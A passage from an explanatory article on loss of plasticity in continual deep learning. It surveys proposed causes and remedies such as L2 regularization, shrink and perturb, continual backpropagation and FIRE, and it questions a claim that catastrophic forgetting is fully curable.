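Four equally strong patterns have an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so most units contribute little new to the next task.

The fourth explanation concerns the curvature of the new task's loss. In 2023, Clare Lyle and colleagues linked plasticity loss to curvature that becomes sharper during earlier training. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that when a network fails to learn a task, most of the useful directions of curvature have already vanished by the time the task begins. Both findings can hold if a few directions become very sharp while the rest become flat.

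Weight growth, dying units and falling rank often occur together, so cases where only some of them occur are more informative. In Dohare and colleagues' shuffled-digit experiment, adding a penalty on large weights stopped their growth and reduced the loss of plasticity, but units kept dying and the rank kept falling. Shrink and perturb, a method that shrinks the weights and adds noise, nearly eliminated the loss of plasticity even though its effective rank was lower than with ordinary training. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, left all three measures about the same as ordinary training but made the loss of plasticity worse. So a network with a low rank can still learn, and a network can get worse at learning without a matching change in any of the three measures.

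The language models give similar counterexamples. The model with 106 million weights became worse at learning between the eighth and twentieth cycles, even though its average weight size fell steadily. The model with 53 million weights became better at learning over the first seven cycles, even though its weights grew. More than 95% of the units in one of that model's layers became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, inactive units did not become more common after the fifth cycle. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use. Some heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text and others came to focus on very few positions, but neither change matched the loss of plasticity across models.

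*AltNet* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement learning method, also concludes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown and that no proposed measure explains it consistently across settings.

In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki et al. (2026) use theory to explain how some of these changes can trap a network. They identify two kinds of trap, frozen units and cloned units. Cloned units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so they compute the same output and receive the same gradients. Every gradient step then changes them identically, and they remain copies. Compressing information into few patterns helps a network generalize on a fixed dataset, but it also leads the network into these traps. This would explain why a change that looks harmless or even useful during one task could hurt learning on the next.

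### Remedies and what they do to old knowledge

**Penalties on the weights.** L2 regularization moves every weight a little towards zero at each step. In the ImageNet experiment, it allowed the network to keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. A variant by Saurabh Kumar, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, called L2 Init, pulls the weights towards their random initial values w₀ instead, by adding

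(λ/2) × (w − w₀)²

to the loss for each weight. EWC has almost the same formula but pulls towards the weights that solved the old task, so the two have opposite effects on old knowledge. With L2 Init, a weight that current data do not hold in place drifts back to where it started. At a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, it loses 0.01% of the remaining distance per step, or 63% over 10,000 steps. Abilities that the current data do not use therefore fade.

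The right regularization strength can be hard to find. In the ant task, L2 regularization prevented the collapse only when it was so strong that the agent could not find better ways of walking. *AltNet* notes that such penalties can also worsen the collapse in rank.

**Shrink and perturb**, which Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams proposed in 2020, multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. This can revive dead units and separate duplicate units. In the two-weight example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) solve task A. Shrinking them by a fifth and adding noise of 0.03 and −0.02 gives (0.43, 0.38). The prediction for A falls from 1 to 0.81, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.018. The method alters useful weights as readily as useless ones, and more noise does more damage. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, too little noise had no effect, and too much made the loss of plasticity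 much worse.

**Continual backpropagation.** Dohare and colleagues' own method resets only units that contribute little. At every step it does the following in each hidden layer:

1. Update the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
2. Update each unit's utility u, a running average of its contribution to the next layer: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …), where h is the unit's output and w₁, w₂ and so on are its outgoing weights.
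3. Consider only the units that have existed for longer than a set number of updates, which gives new ones time to become useful.
4. Occasionally take the unit with the lowest utility, draw new random incoming weights for it and set its outgoing weights to zero.

Because its outgoing weights are zero, the new unit has no effect on the output until training changes those weights. Resets are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

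Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and did best on the ImageNet tasks. At the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. It had therefore kept generally useful features. On the ant, Dohare and colleagues combined it with slight L2 regularization, because its results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

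Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random element that gradient descent doesn't provide. Their results are less clear-cut, because plain L2 regularization, which adds no randomness, also kept the network learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

**Resetting single weights.** *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2025) compared a new algorithm that resets individual weights with continual backpropagation and ReDo, which reset whole units. Resetting weights worked better in networks with few units and in networks with layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activations. Otherwise the two approaches were equally effective.

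This result is relevant to transformers because they use layer normalization, but the evidence on them is mixed. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, found that reset-based methods failed to restore plasticity in vision transformers, while methods that regulate the updates worked better. The attention layers became increasingly unstable, and the feedforward layers deteriorated even more.

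A full reset erases all earlier training from the weights, including useful knowledge. It works for agents with a large replay buffer, because the new network can relearn from the stored experience. PPO keeps very little experience, so a full reset would return the agent to where it began. To limit the disruption, an agent can keep several networks and reset one at a time, so that the others can still act while the new one learns. *AltNet* describes this approach, called Reset Deep Ensembles.

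**FIRE.** Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change to the weights that restores a good starting point. For a table of weights W, they measure plasticity by the deviation from isometry

‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the bars mean the sum of the squared entries and I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The deviation is zero when the layer preserves lengths, so that it neither stretches nor shrinks any direction. Han and colleagues proved that lowering it limits how sharp the curvature can be, keeps the rank up and evens out the activity of the units. Among all the tables with zero deviation, FIRE then picks the one closest to the old weights:

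W(WᵀW)^(−½)

If a layer scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.2, the new weight matrix keeps both directions but scales each by 1.

An exact calculation takes a lot of compute, so FIRE approximates it by dividing W by its overall size to get X, then repeating X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. In the example, the two factors start at 1.00 and 0.07. After five rounds they are 1.00 and 0.47, so the difference shrinks from fifteenfold to about twofold. Han and colleagues found that five rounds were enough in practice, and the calculation added less than 1% to training time.

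In the experiments, FIRE was applied each time new data arrived. On two of three image benchmarks, it beat every other method, and accuracy dropped only slightly after each reset, compared with a sharp drop after full resets. On the third, which used a transformer, DASH did better in one test. DASH uses the data to decide how much to shrink the weights. In a language model with about 100 million weights, FIRE kept working after long pretraining, but a full reset did worse than no reset because it erased too much of what the model had learned.

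Continual backpropagation and ReDo did poorly in these tests. Han and colleagues explain that keeping a network able to fit its training data does little for its accuracy on new examples. Dohare and colleagues had also distinguished losing the ability to fit training data from losing the ability to generalize to new examples, and they do not know whether the two losses have the same cause.

In all of FIRE's experiments, the network had access to past data, so it could repair any damage to old abilities by training on that data again. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test FIRE without that access.

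Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) report in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* that the loss of plasticity disappeared in several kinds of task when they added a replay buffer and processed its contents with a transformer, without resets or penalties. They conjecture that the transformer adapts through in-context learning. If so, its weights would need to change less for each new task, which may be why replay helped here even though training on all the old data did not prevent the CIFAR-100 network from losing plasticity.

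### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the continual backpropagation paper, made a stronger claim in a 2026 podcast. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, according to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

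The published experiments cannot support this claim because they do not measure forgetting. In the ImageNet experiment, tasks rarely came back, and the score was accuracy on the current task. The shuffled-digits experiment also tested only new learning, and the CIFAR-100 network kept all its old data. In their slides, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare explain that when they say deep learning does not work for continual learning, they mean that learning slows down. The 2024 paper states that continual backpropagation in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem".

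There are two reasons to expect the algorithm to forget. First, it still updates all the weights by ordinary gradient descent. In the two-weight example, the weights would move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) during training on task B, and the network would lose task A as before. Second, its resets can remove old skills. If a unit is active only in winter conditions, its utility falls by 1% per update in summer and is below 1% of its old value after 500 updates. The unit then becomes one of the first candidates for replacement, although the agent will need it again.

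Dohare and colleagues suggest that a utility score that also credits units for their earlier usefulness might reduce forgetting. Sutton may have meant something like this when he referred to the ideas behind the algorithm. The score would have to protect useful units from gradient descent as well as from resets. It would then resemble EWC's importance scores and raise the same question of how long to protect a skill that the current data do not use.

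A network that stays plastic can also relearn quickly, so forgetting does less harm, though it still happens. But in Chua and colleagues' experiments with simulated bodies, where old conditions returned, methods that reset weights to preserve plasticity did worse than EWC.
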